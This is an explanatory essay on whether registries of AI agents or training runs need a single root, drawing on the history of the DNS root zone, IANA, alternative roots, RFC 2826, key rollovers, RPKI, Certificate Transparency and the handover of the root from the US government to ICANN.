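# Should a global registry of AI agents or training runs have a single root? Evidence from the history of IANA and the DNS

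## What do identifiers, registries and roots do?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts on someone's behalf with limited supervision. A training run is one computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Companies, standards bodies and governments are building registries of agents, and others have proposed registries of large training runs. Does either kind of registry need a single body at the top to work worldwide? The usual precedent is the internet's domain name system, because every public domain name depends on one short file, the root zone.

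An identifier is a string, such as a passport number or a domain name, that stands for one thing within a given system. A namespace is the set of identifiers that a system can assign, together with the rules for assigning them. A registry is the authoritative record of which identifier belongs to whom, or the body that keeps that record. A large namespace is too much work for one body, so the body at the top hands parts of it to others. Engineers call this delegation, and the point where it starts the root.

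### One lookup, from browser to answer

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as www.example.com into the numerical addresses by which computers reach one another. Looking up an identifier to obtain the data attached to it is called resolution. Huston (2025), in *The Root of the DNS*, works through the lookup of the author's own website, www.potaroo.net, and every other public name follows the same path:

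1. A browser hands the name to a recursive resolver, a server that performs lookups for many users and usually belongs to an internet provider or an employer.
2. The resolver sends the name to a root server. The root server holds no address for www.potaroo.net, so it returns a list of the servers that answer for .net, the top-level domain.
3. The resolver sends the same query to a .net server, which returns a list of the servers that answer for potaroo.net.
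4. A potaroo.net server returns the address, and the resolver passes it back to the browser.

The lookup works through the name from right to left, so the name itself lays out the route. A resolver can discover every server along that route except the first, and for that one it needs a list in advance. IANA's *Root Name Servers* gives the current list of 13, and many resolver programs ship with a copy. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, keeps the internet's central registries.)

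Resolvers seldom go back to the root, because they store the answers they receive. In ICANN's *How it Works* (2026), a public session in Mumbai, two root server operators explained that a resolver may typically keep an answer from the root for 48 hours, so after one lookup of a .net name it can go straight to the .net servers for the next. A busy resolver may serve millions of people, whose lookups quickly build up its stored answers. According to the root server operators' *FAQ*, typically less than 1% of queries require a resolver to contact the root again. If every root server became unreachable, names would keep working for a while, then stop working one after another as the stored answers expired.

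### What the root zone holds

The root zone is a text file. For each top-level domain, it lists the servers that answer for that domain, their addresses, and in most cases a fingerprint of the cryptographic key the domain uses to sign its data. It has no entry for example.com, or for any name that a member of the public can buy.

The root zone file is small. A full signed copy took up 2.2 megabytes in March 2025. Leber's *Global IPv6 Deployment Progress Report* counted 1,436 top-level domains in the copy of 2 April 2026, down from the peak of 1,547 that Huston gives for August 2017. DNIB's *The Domain Name Industry Brief* (2026) counted 401.6 million names registered under top-level domains at the end of June 2026, an average of about 280,000 each.

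Its contents also change slowly. In the 13 months to February 2026, IANA (2026) logged 727 routine technical requests, such as a new server for an existing domain, and the monthly total ranged from 21 to 108. It logged far fewer requests to create or transfer a top-level domain, with 14 for generic domains such as .shop and three for country domains such as .uk. Most of the July 2026 entries in IANA's *Root Operations Audit Report* (2026) are routine. They include a new server for Russia's domain, a new key fingerprint for .paris and a change of contacts for New Zealand's domain. A request to transfer Azerbaijan's domain to a new manager, filed on 1 April, was still pending at the end of July.

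### Who does what around the root

No single organisation runs the whole root. ICANN, the California nonprofit to which the US government gradually passed control, sets policy on whether new top-level domains may exist, who may run them and on what terms. Country domains are a partial exception, since their managers largely make their own rules. IANA, now part of ICANN, does the clerical work of checking and recording changes.

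According to IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process*, a top-level domain manager who wants to add a server submits the change to IANA, normally through an online form. IANA checks that the request is complete, then runs technical tests. It also emails the domain's registered contacts for confirmation. The change then goes to Verisign, an American company that edits the root zone file as the Root Zone Maintainer. According to Verisign's *Root Zone Maintainer’s Monthly Service Level Report* (2026), 99% of routine technical changes in February 2026 completed the publication step within 23.5 hours, against the 72-hour limit in its contract with ICANN.

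Verisign puts the finished file on a private set of servers, and the root server operators copy it from there. Ray (2026), who directs DNS operations at one of the operators, says they copy the whole file each time because its cryptographic signatures change twice a day, even when nothing else does.

There are 12 of these operators for the 13 named root servers, because Verisign runs two. Nine of the operators are American, including Verisign, two universities, NASA, the US Army and ICANN itself. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. One participant in the Mumbai session questioned this concentration in the United States. The machines are spread far more widely, with 2,015 around the world in March 2026. They share the 13 names through anycast, in which many machines use the same address and the network carries each query to one of them, usually nearby. The operators pay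 their own costs and have spare capacity. Early in the summer of 2026 they were receiving about 1.6 million queries a second. Faulty behaviour after a software update in one group of networks then doubled the load for a week, but the Root Server Operators' *June 2026 Traffic Increase* (2026) reports no measurable effect on service.

The operators do not decide what the file contains. They have committed to serving it complete and unmodified, and their *FAQ* says they may politely decline or ignore requests to block a country or a top-level domain. But they see the queries, and many resolvers still send the root the full name a user wants, although the root needs only the last part. Huston describes the resulting data as highly valuable and asks whether a larger group of operators could resist selling it.

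Below the root, each top-level domain has its own registry, which keeps the database of names within it. Registrars take applications from the public and enter them in that database. Roles overlap here too. Verisign is the registry for .com, which has 166.6 million names, and it also edits the root zone and operates two root servers.

### Five jobs that a registry can do

A registry can do at least five jobs: keep identifiers unique, resolve them, authenticate whoever presents one, attribute actions to an owner, and suspend or revoke an entry. People often treat these as one service when they speak of "registering" an agent. The DNS does some of these jobs well and others poorly or through separate bodies.

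Uniqueness means that no two holders have the same identifier at the same time. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB, 2000), a committee of engineers that oversees the internet's technical design, says that each domain name must have a single set of records, and that each domain, including the root, must have a single maintainer who prevents clashes. The rule applies separately at each level, so the .com registry makes sure that only one party holds example.com and doesn't need to consult anyone about example.org. Whether the same rule requires a single root in other systems is a separate question.

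Resolving a domain name usually produces a network address. An agent's identifier could instead resolve to a public key, a description of what the agent can do, or the name of the company behind it. Resolution only helps someone who already has the identifier. Finding an unknown agent that can perform a given task is a different service, which works more like a search engine. *AI Trust & Governance With DNS* (Williams, 2026) calls this service discovery. Williams, who works for Infoblox, a company that sells DNS products, argues that agents need a shared discovery layer because they increasingly deal with each other without any earlier relationship.

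Authentication is harder to define, because a relying party (whoever must decide whether to accept an identifier or credential) may have two doubts. One is whether the registry's data is genuine. The DNS checks this with a chain of signatures. The root zone contains a fingerprint of .net's key, the .net zone contains a fingerprint of potaroo.net's key, and the root's own key is at the top of the chain. A resolver that has accepted the root key in advance can check every link below it. A key accepted in this way is called a trust anchor, and IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* identifies the root key as the trust anchor for the whole DNS.

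Replacing a trust anchor takes years, because the new key must reach every resolver that checks signatures before the old one goes out of use. ICANN and Verisign first signed the root in 2010. They planned to change the key in 2017, then waited a year because signals from resolvers were confusing and some operators and software developers had not prepared. The next change came on 11 October 2026. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that most resolvers pick up a new key automatically after seeing it in the root zone for 30 days, and that any resolver without it would fail to resolve names from the day of the switch. Japan's domain registry, JPRS, wrote in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN had reported that the change went as planned and that it was investigating reports of some affected systems.

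The relying party may also doubt whoever is presenting the identifier. If an agent claims to act for example.com, the relying party can ask it to publish a particular code in that domain's DNS records, which only someone who controls the domain can do. The test proves control of the name, but it doesn't show that the holder is honest or competent, or even that it is the company one would expect from the name.

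Attribution means tracing an action to the person or organisation responsible for it. Authentication alone does not achieve this, because an agent could present the same valid key on every visit and its victims could still have no one to sue. For top-level domains, IANA keeps a database of responsible organisations and contacts alongside the root zone file. Maintaining it takes considerable work. IANA logged 937 routine non-technical requests in the same 13 months, more than the technical ones. Records are worse further down the hierarchy, because buyers can give registrars false contact details and privacy services often hide the true ones from the public.

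A registry can also suspend an entry or revoke it permanently. In the DNS this does not take effect immediately, because resolvers keep using a stored answer until it expires. For a record in the root that can take two days, during which an agent can do a lot of damage. Williams overstates the case in presenting takedown as a universal process that all of the roughly 1,000 domain registries support. The policy Williams names, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, deals with trademark disputes, and many country domains have their own procedures.

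### What people want to register

A more technical definition of an agent comes from a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. *Defining the layered identity management model for agentic AI* (Comparin, 2026) proposed defining an agent as autonomous software, directed by a large AI model, that interprets goals and acts on them, often by calling on outside tools or other agents. Such an agent might need an identifier if, for example, it orders supplies for a company. The seller wants to know that the agent is the one it claims to be, that the company has authorised it to buy, and that the order falls within that authority. If the order turns out to be a mistake, both sides will want a record of who authorised what. The seller and the company still decide what the agent may do, but they can hardly do so without a reliable identifier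 to attach the permissions to.

It is less obvious what the identifier should stand for. Comparin separates four candidates: the software client that a given protocol recognises, the agent as a lasting entity wherever it runs, the network address where it offers a service, and the particular running copy. Each has its own kind of identifier, credentials and issuer, and Comparin leaves open in the slides which of the four should carry accountability. The choice matters greatly for a registry. A company might run one customer service agent as 10,000 simultaneous copies, most lasting a few minutes, and the registry would need either one stable entry for the agent or a stream of new entries every hour for the copies.

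There are far fewer training runs than agents, and the large ones occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Advocates of registration want governments to learn of powerful models before their developers release them. An entry might state who is training the model, where, and with how much computing power, so that a regulator could ask for safety tests before release or check the run against a legal limit. It could also help trace a finished model to its developer. The rules would again have to define what counts as a new run, because developers build a model in several stages and often start from an earlier one. Speed matters much less than it does for agents, because nobody sends messages to a training run. The main users would be regulators and inspectors, for whom a false or missing entry is a bigger problem than a slow reply.

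## Is a single root a technical necessity?

In May 2000, the Internet Architecture Board published RFC 2826, a memo declaring it "not technically feasible" for the public DNS to have more than one root. ICANN and its supporters have since cited the memo against rival roots. It contains three arguments, which differ in strength and scope.

### The case for one root

The first argument is that two parties can communicate only if they use the same symbols and understand them in the same way. The IAB adds that in a public network each symbol must also mean the same thing everywhere, because anyone may pass a name on to anyone else. A shop that prints a web address on a poster cannot know which resolver a passer-by will use. If resolvers used different roots, two people could enter the same address and reach different sites.

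Second, DNS software assumes that each domain's maintainer makes changes one at a time to a single master copy. If two bodies published conflicting records for the same domain, a resolver would have no way to detect the conflict or choose between them. It would accept the first matching answer as valid. The IAB pointed out that hundreds of millions of computers already ran software that assumed a single master copy, which made the assumption hard to change.

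The third argument is about each resolver's list of root servers, which operators install by hand or with the software. Unlike other DNS data, the list never expires, and the IAB wrote that it was years out of date at many sites. If a resolver has both current and stale addresses and the servers' answers conflict, it cannot determine which servers are real, so a malicious root server is very difficult to shut out. One root server, J, changed its address in 2002, and the old address was still receiving queries 13 years later.

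Under the second argument, the IAB concedes that two rival bodies, Y and Z, could both issue names within one domain without ever issuing the same name, if they agreed on a rule for dividing the names. For example, Y could issue names with an odd number of characters, such as "cat", and Z could issue names with an even number, such as "lion". The IAB does not count this as an exception, because Y and Z create a single namespace by agreeing on the rule. But neither body in this example has authority over the other. There has to be a single set of rules, but several organisations can apply it.

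Such a rule determines who may issue a name, but not who should get it. If two companies ask Z for "visa", Z still has to choose between them.

### What happened to the other roots

Rival roots already existed when the IAB wrote its memo. Eugene Kashpureff and two partners had founded AlterNIC in 1995 to sell names under their own top-level domains, at lower prices than the official registry. More followed in 1996, soon after Network Solutions, the company that registered .com names, began to charge $50 a year. These roots used the same protocol and software as the official one, and to reach them users only had to point their resolvers at different servers.

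Mueller (2001), then a telecommunications policy researcher at Syracuse University, argues in *Competing DNS Roots* that the claim that competing roots are technically infeasible is wrong if taken literally. He notes that the DNS specifications don't say who runs the root or where its servers are. Nothing in them prevents operators from disagreeing about either.

By mid-2000, only 0.3% of the world's name servers pointed to an alternative root, according to an estimate that Mueller cites. A name that most people cannot look up is worth little to its buyer, and few people will change their settings to reach names that hardly anyone uses. Mueller considers this network effect the only real barrier to competition between roots.

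How much harm a second root does depends on what is in it. Mueller distinguishes three cases:

| Contents of the rival root | What users of the ICANN root get | What users of the rival root get |
|---|---|---|
| The same as ICANN's | Every name works | Every name works |
| ICANN's domains plus extra ones | Names under the extra domains fail | Every name works |
| Some of the same domains, assigned to different bodies | ICANN's version of the disputed names | The rival's version of the disputed names |

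The commercial roots chose the middle course. In November 2000 ICANN approved seven new top-level domains. 43 organisations had applied for nearly 300, each organisation paying a non-refundable fee of $50,000. New.net, a company founded by unsuccessful applicants, responded in March 2001 by launching 20 domains of its own. Its customers installed a browser plug-in or used a cooperating internet provider, and they could still reach everything in ICANN's root. Everyone else got an error when they tried a New.net name, such as one ending in .hola.

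ICANN itself caused the best-known conflict of the period. Leah Gallegos had been running .biz in an alternative root since the spring of 2000, and that November ICANN gave .biz to a different registry. At the same meeting, and under the same protocol, the board avoided a similar clash over .web after one member, Vint Cerf, pointed to an existing registry outside the ICANN root. Gallegos told the US Congress in February 2001 that ICANN was putting her out of business. The network effect would predict that outcome for the smaller of two roots with the same domain.

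ICANN's president set out the opposing view in May 2001 in *A Unique, Authoritative Root for the DNS* (Lynn, 2001). Lynn warned that with multiple roots, email could reach the wrong person and payments the wrong site, and that users would seldom know why, because somebody else usually configures their resolver. Lynn added that a stray record from an alternative root could misdirect even people who had never chosen that root, because DNS servers pass stored records to one another and the records don't show which root they came from. Kashpureff had exploited a closely related weakness in July 1997 to divert visitors from the official registry's website to AlterNIC's.

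This last hazard is a property of the protocol, so it supports the IAB's argument. The other harms arise only when two roots give conflicting answers, and Mueller accused ICANN's supporters of deliberately blurring the difference between conflicting domains and extra ones. Lynn also acknowledged that the original DNS design included a safe way to run alternative roots. Every DNS record has a class number, and each class can have a separate tree of names, although almost all ordinary traffic uses one class.

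Critics have called the IAB's memo political as well as technical. Mueller says it conflates whether other roots can exist, whether they should, and what to do about those that do. Bortzmeyer, a French DNS specialist who was using an alternative root at home, is more sympathetic. In *RFC 2826 : IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2006), Bortzmeyer calls the memo "very political" but agrees with its main point, that unambiguous names require a single root. Bortzmeyer objects that the IAB often presents this sensible requirement as a law of nature that the protocol imposes.

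A single global root doesn't seem to be technically necessary. The DNS protocol requires each lookup to start from one root, and each domain within that root to have one set of records, but it doesn't require everybody to start from the same root. People do so because a name is more useful when everyone else can look it up.

The distinction affects how much competition can restrain whoever runs the root. Mueller argued that ICANN should tolerate rivals, because one could succeed only if ICANN had done something seriously wrong. But the same network effect protects an incumbent that is merely slow or expensive. Dissatisfaction with ICANN was widespread in 2001, yet most users didn't switch to another root. Mueller thought that a very large company such as Microsoft, or the government of a populous country, could overcome the network effect. ICANN's security advisory committee (SSAC) reached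 a similar view in *Alternative TLD Name Systems and Roots* (2006). It found little evidence that commercial roots would win a significant share, and considered governments a more credible threat. One of the governments' grievances was the lack of top-level domains in scripts such as Arabic and Chinese.

ICANN later removed some of these motives by adding domains in other scripts, starting in 2010, and then more than a thousand new generic domains. SSAC had listed .shop, .tech and .law among the labels that alternative operators were selling, and all three are now in the official root.

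### Blockchain names and accidental collisions

Alternatives kept appearing after the supply of official domains grew. Newer ones record names on a blockchain, a ledger kept in matching copies on many computers. For example, the Ethereum Name Service sells names ending in .eth, and Unstoppable Domains sells names with several other endings. Some buyers want a readable label for a cryptocurrency account or a name that no company can take away. A few browsers, including Brave, can look up some of these names directly.

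Blockchain naming systems replace the company that keeps the registry with a ledger maintained by a network of computers, but they still depend on a single record. The computers must agree on the order of entries so that only the first valid claim to a name succeeds. This closely resembles the single master copy in the IAB's second argument. Agreement within one ledger also doesn't prevent a clash with another. In 2022 Unstoppable Domains stopped supporting .coin after learning that another blockchain project, Emercoin, had used the same ending since 2014.

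Some registry operators and possible applicants for new domains have expressed interest in linking the two systems by offering the same name in both. ICANN has since convened a technical group to study the risks. SSAC has also drafted a wider review of alternatives to the DNS, including the Ethereum Name Service and Unstoppable Domains.

Names can clash even when nobody creates a rival root. Many companies gave their internal computers names under .corp, which did not exist in the public DNS. If an employee's laptop looked for payroll.corp from a hotel, the public root servers would reply that the domain did not exist. If ICANN had created .corp, the same lookup could have led to a stranger's server. Verisign explained that a new top-level domain could disrupt systems whose designers had reasonably assumed it would never exist.

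Companies applied for .corp, .home and .mail in 2012, but ICANN abandoned all the applications in 2018 because the names conflicted with ones already in use on private networks. In 2024 it reserved .internal for private use, so that companies can choose names that will never clash with a public domain. The .corp problem is good evidence for the IAB's first argument, because the names worked well inside each company but became dangerous when a laptop used them on an outside network. The problem also shows that a central allocator cannot prevent every collision, since it controls only its own namespace and people can use unassigned names without asking.

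### How hard is it to change the root?

The IAB foresaw that the root's signing key would raise the same problem as its server addresses, since resolvers need both in advance. The key change of 11 October 2026 therefore tested the third argument, and the change succeeded.

Preparation took more than two years. ICANN generated the new key in 2024 and published it in the root zone in January 2025, 21 months before it went into service. Wessels and Arends found that about 500 days after publication, over 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it.

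Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, published a few days after the root zone key change, reported no major disruption but found isolated failures. One administrator wrote that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer resolve signed domains and that messages were stuck. The owner of an ASUS router found that its software contained only the old key. ICANN had also reported minimal disruption after the first key change in 2018.

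The schedule was harder to keep. According to *Rolling the root key* (2026) from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, a root key has a nominal life of five years, but eight years passed between the two changes. Wessels and Arends write that the original plan was to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted this by preventing the usual in-person signing ceremonies. ICANN then had to discard a key it had generated in 2023 because the key would have outlasted support for the hardware protecting it.

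Resolvers are also slow to drop old keys. About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still have the original 2010 key, which ICANN revoked in 2019. According to JPRS, the key that went out of use in October 2026 is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief reports that ICANN also plans to change the type of signature, with a new key in 2027 and the current method ending in 2029.

All this supports the IAB's advice to manage a root cautiously. It gives less support to having only one, because a second root would face the same work with its own users without making the first root's task harder. The procedure does favor the incumbent, however, because a resolver will automatically adopt a new root key only if a key it already trusts has signed it. ICANN can therefore change its key with little effort from most operators, while a rival must persuade each operator to change the settings by hand.

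### Uniqueness without an allocator

Many identifiers need no registry to keep them unique. Suppose that everyone who needs one generates a random number of 128 bits. There are 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so the chance that two particular people get the same number is 1 in 2^128. Among n people there are about n²/2 pairs. Multiplying the two gives the approximate chance of any collision at all:

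n²/2 × 1/2^128 = n²/2^129

With a trillion identifiers, the chance of a collision is about 1.5 in 10^15. It would not reach one half until there were about 2 × 10^19 identifiers. Nobody has to approve the identifiers or keep a central list of them.

The calculation assumes that the numbers are random. Between 2006 and 2008, a fault in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, limited its cryptographic software to about 32,000 keys of each type and size. With so few keys, a group of just over 200 machines was more likely than not to include two with the same key.

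Anyone can copy a random identifier, but public-key cryptography lets the holder prove control of it. The holder generates a private key and a matching public key, then uses the public key, or a short fingerprint of it, as the identifier. Only someone with the private key can produce signatures that match the identifier. Designers usually prefer 256-bit fingerprints because an attacker can generate huge numbers of keys in search of two with the same fingerprint, and at 128 bits that search takes only about 2^64 attempts.

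Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, uses identifiers of this kind. A website on Tor derives its own address, 56 characters followed by .onion, from its public key. No registry assigns these addresses. But the .onion ending still had to be kept out of the ordinary DNS, so in 2015 the internet's main standards body reserved it to prevent ICANN from giving it to anyone else.

Few people could remember a Tor address, and random numbers don't help someone who wants the name "visa". The payment company wants that name because of what it already means, and immigration lawyers and travel agencies might too. If each could claim it without consulting the others, a customer who typed it would not know whose site would appear. Somebody has to choose between the claimants, whether by who applied first, by auction or by trademark law. Trademark law can let several businesses share a word, as Delta the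 airline and Delta the tap maker do, because shoppers can tell from context which one they are dealing with, but a DNS lookup doesn't include that context.

Engineers often sum up the problem as Zooko's triangle, the claim that names cannot be at once meaningful to people, secure and free of central control. *Why Naming Matters* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rejects this claim, arguing that it confuses coordination with control and wrongly assumes that a secure name must itself be a key. In the paper's design, every person, organisation and AI agent would have a DNS name tied to a separate key, and each organisation would choose its own trust anchors.

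Zhang and colleagues draw a useful distinction between naming and trust, but they accept that ICANN still has to coordinate top-level domains. They also warn that systems with self-issued identifiers tend to end up depending on central services in practice. Their examples come from Decentralized Identifiers, a web standard for identifiers that holders can create for themselves. One variety, did:web, relies on the DNS. Another stores its data on the Ethereum blockchain, but most software reads that data through a central provider.

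### One namespace, several trust anchors

Internet routing already combines a single namespace with several trust anchors. Networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and for many years they mostly accepted each other's announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to its addresses. The announcement spread abroad and made YouTube unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

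The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) defends against such errors. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement that names the network allowed to announce the block. Other networks check the signature and can reject an announcement that contradicts the statement. More than half of internet routes now have this protection.

IP addresses all come from IANA, which gives large blocks to five regional registries. The registries divide these blocks among networks, so no two networks should hold the same block. In 2010 the IAB recommended that RPKI also have a single trust anchor, to match this hierarchy. Instead, each of the five registries published its own, and validation software normally accepts all five.

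Having five trust anchors, one for each regional registry, avoids giving one body the power to invalidate every signature, but it also gives attackers more targets. The registries later widened their anchors to cover the whole address space, partly so that moving addresses between regions would not accidentally break valid certificates. As a result, software will accept a statement from any of the five registries about any address, even one assigned by another registry. An intruder who controlled one registry's keys could therefore approve false routes for networks in any region.

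The web has the same weakness on a larger scale. When a browser opens a secure connection to example.com, the site presents a certificate that links the name to a public key. A certificate authority, usually a company or nonprofit, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities their software accepts, and their lists contain dozens of organisations. Unless a site takes extra precautions, any of these authorities can issue a certificate for it, even one the site's owner has never heard of.

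In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One covered Google's sites, including Gmail. An attacker who could also redirect a victim's traffic could use this certificate to read the victim's email, and most browsers would show no warning. Investigators later found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the certificate.

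In July, DigiNotar noticed the break-in and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't tell the public. The attack came to light in late August, about seven weeks after that certificate was issued, because a user in Iran asked about a warning in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome contained a list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September. The Dutch government had to replace certificates for many of its online services in a hurry, but most of the web carried on as normal. Removing the only trust anchor in a system would have been much harder.

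Google engineers responded to the wider problem with Certificate Transparency, which they published as a specification in 2013. Under this system:

1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority normally sends a preliminary version to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the entry, usually within a day, and the authority attaches these promises to the certificate.
3. The browser rejects a new certificate that lacks promises from enough logs.
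4. Owners of websites, or services that work for them, search the logs for certificates that they didn't request.

The logs are designed so that an operator cannot delete or alter an old entry without leaving evidence. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in them since 2018, and Safari and Firefox now have similar rules. If this system had been in place in 2011, Google could have spotted the false certificate in July. Somebody still has to read the logs, and an attacker may have hours or days before anyone reacts. Several organisations run the logs, so the web gained a shared public record without appointing a single certificate authority.

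An identifier needs a single allocator when people compete for particular strings because of their meaning, and strangers must be able to use those strings without knowing the context. A domain such as visa.com meets both conditions. A public key doesn't meet the first, because nobody else wants that exact number, and a nickname used only within one company doesn't meet the second. Even when both conditions hold, several bodies can share the work of allocation if they follow one set of rules, and each relying party can decide for itself whose signatures to trust.

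## How did control of the DNS root pass from the US government to ICANN?

For about 15 years, the body that allocated top-level domains was in effect one researcher. Jon Postel was a graduate student in Los Angeles when he began to keep the list of names and addresses for ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network. He carried on after moving to the University of Southern California, and the department's research agency, DARPA, paid for the work. People came to call it the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, but no law or charter had created such an authority. In NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), the US government described IANA as "a function more than an entity". (NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is the part of the US Commerce Department that later oversaw the root.)

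### Postel's rules

Postel set out his principles in *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation* (RFC 1591), a memo from March 1994. He called the manager of each top-level domain a trustee, with a duty to serve internet users everywhere and, for a country domain, the nation as well. He considered talk of "rights" and "ownership" inappropriate. A manager had to apply the same rules to every applicant, and a country domain needed at least one official contact who lived in the country.

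If rival groups wanted to run the same domain, IANA tried to get them to agree and generally changed nothing until they did. It would step in only if the existing manager had seriously misbehaved. IANA required messages from both the old and new managers before a transfer.

Postel also kept IANA out of arguments it had no standing to settle. In a dispute over a name, the registry's only job was to give each side the other's contact details. To avoid deciding which places counted as countries, he used the two-letter codes on the International Organization for Standardization's list, which had its own procedure for adding entries.

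These rules worked well when somebody else had already made the hard choice, or when the parties could be persuaded to agree on one. They offered little help with new generic domains, which had no outside list. Postel didn't expect the question to come up, writing in the same memo that it was "extremely unlikely" that anyone would create more top-level domains beyond the seven generic ones and the country codes.

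### Network Solutions and the quarrel over new domains

Registering names had meanwhile become a business, and only Network Solutions could sell .com names. The company had taken over registration under the National Science Foundation's *NSF Cooperative Agreement* (1993), for an estimated $4.2 million over almost six years. It also ran the "A" root server, from which the other root servers copied the root zone. Registrants paid nothing at first, but the foundation's *NSF Cooperative Agreement No. NCR-9218742* (1995) introduced a $50 annual fee, and 30% of the money went into a fund for internet infrastructure. By February 1998 the fund had collected more than $46 million, which implies that customers had paid over $150 million.

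Postel responded in May 1996 by proposing up to 50 new competing registries, each with as many as three top-level domains, for a maximum of 150. Many engineers objected, and revised drafts did not produce agreement. IANA and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports internet standards, then set up a committee that included the World Intellectual Property Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The committee proposed seven new domains that a consortium of registrars would share, with compulsory mediation and arbitration when a trademark owner objected to a name. Businesses complained that engineers had dominated the committee, and some trademark owners thought the plan burdened them too much.

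Mueller told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, that the computer scientists in charge were technically very competent but were now making policy about markets and trademarks. Adding .shop to the root zone was technically trivial, and the harder task was choosing who would profit from it. Postel's authority rested on engineers' respect, and he had no mandate from the people who stood to lose. In July 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the DNS.

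### Postel moves the root

On 28 January 1998, Postel asked root server operators to copy the root zone from a machine at his institute instead of from Network Solutions. The data was identical, so users would not have noticed. But whoever ran the machine being copied could, in principle, change what the rest of the internet saw. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012), he emailed eight of the 12 operators and they did as he asked. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five servers had switched.

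The Commerce Department had not expected this. Becky Burr, a department official, told the Associated Press that the government was very concerned and that Postel had not consulted it (press quotations collected in Donelan 2003, *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core*). On 3 February Postel wrote to the operators again to say that a test was complete and to ask them to go back to the Network Solutions server.

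People who knew Postel still disagree about what he was doing. He told reporters that he was checking whether the root could move without interrupting service. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, points out that Postel's original request to the operators did not use the word "test" or suggest that the change was temporary. The request described the change as a small step towards IANA editing and publishing the root zone itself. Simon also has a taped interview in which Ira Magaziner, Clinton's adviser on internet policy, recalls that Postel suggested calling it a test to save face.

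Others explain Postel's test differently. In *DNS root redirection test*, a participant in the earlier committee recalls rumours that Network Solutions might "go rogue" and declare independence from IANA, which would have given Postel a reason to check that the operators could switch. Simon replies that nobody has produced documents showing that the danger had suddenly become urgent. In *Jon Postel's papers*, Carpenter (2025) writes that Postel was not inclined to power plays, and agrees with a colleague who thought Postel wanted to show how easily the root could move if the operators trusted the person asking. Magaziner said publicly in 1998 that Postel had been within his rights, but he would probably have said the same if the two had agreed on a way to save face.

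The wording of the request favours Simon's reading, though the change could have been both a political move and a technical trial. No contract obliged the operators to follow Postel. Several did so because they were used to trusting him, and a few days of pressure from Washington were enough to reverse the change.

### The Green Paper, the White Paper and ICANN

Two days after Postel's request, the government issued a plan, NTIA's *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually called the Green Paper. NTIA proposed a private nonprofit corporation that would allocate blocks of internet addresses, oversee the root servers, decide when to add top-level domains and coordinate protocol numbers. During the handover, the government and IANA would add up to five new top-level domains. Network Solutions would give up control of the A server when the government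 told it to.

Postel said in the Los Angeles Times' *Net's Numbers Man Surveys the Domains* that the only workable plan was one that essentially everyone accepted. NTIA received more than 650 comments. In the final version, the White Paper of June 1998, it dropped the five domains and left the question of new domains to the new corporation. It also replaced its proposed regulations with a policy statement that had no legal force.

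NTIA kept its earlier position on other points. Government officials could advise the corporation but should not sit on its board. The corporation would have its headquarters in the United States, where the existing staff and expertise were. Some commenters said that this would impose American law on the internet, and NTIA answered that a headquarters in any other country would attract similar objections. NTIA wanted to complete the transition before 2000 and set 30 September 2000 as the latest date.

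Postel and his lawyer chose ICANN's first board and incorporated the organisation in California on 30 September 1998. Mueller describes their choice of directors as somewhat secret and arbitrary. Postel died on 16 October, before ICANN had started work, so it lost the one person whose instructions the operators were used to following. On 25 November, ICANN and the government signed the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), in which they agreed to prepare the handover together.

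In 1998, the same year it promised to leave, the US government gained an explicit contractual veto over every entry in the root zone. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment 11 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1998), dated 7 October, required Network Solutions to request written direction from a US official before making or rejecting any change to the zone. Before 1998 the company had relied on Postel for these decisions.

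The Commerce Department also wanted ICANN to have members who would elect some of its directors. ICANN delayed, then reduced the number of elected seats. In 2000 internet users around the world elected five directors online, including Karl Auerbach, a persistent critic of ICANN, and Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to Mueller, the rest of the board shut the critics out of its decisions. ICANN abolished the elections in 2002.

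### How the government's approval worked

After 1998 the government's authority rested on three separate agreements, which people often confused:

| Agreement | Other party | What it gave the government | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding, 1998 | ICANN | A say in ICANN's development and in its agreements for .com, .net and .org | A looser set of mutual commitments replaced it in 2009 |
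| IANA contract, from 2000 | ICANN | The choice of who processed requests, and on what terms | Expired on 1 October 2016 |
| Cooperative agreement, 1993 | Network Solutions, later Verisign | Approval of each change to the root zone, and limits on the price of .com | Root duties ended in October 2016, but the .com part continues |

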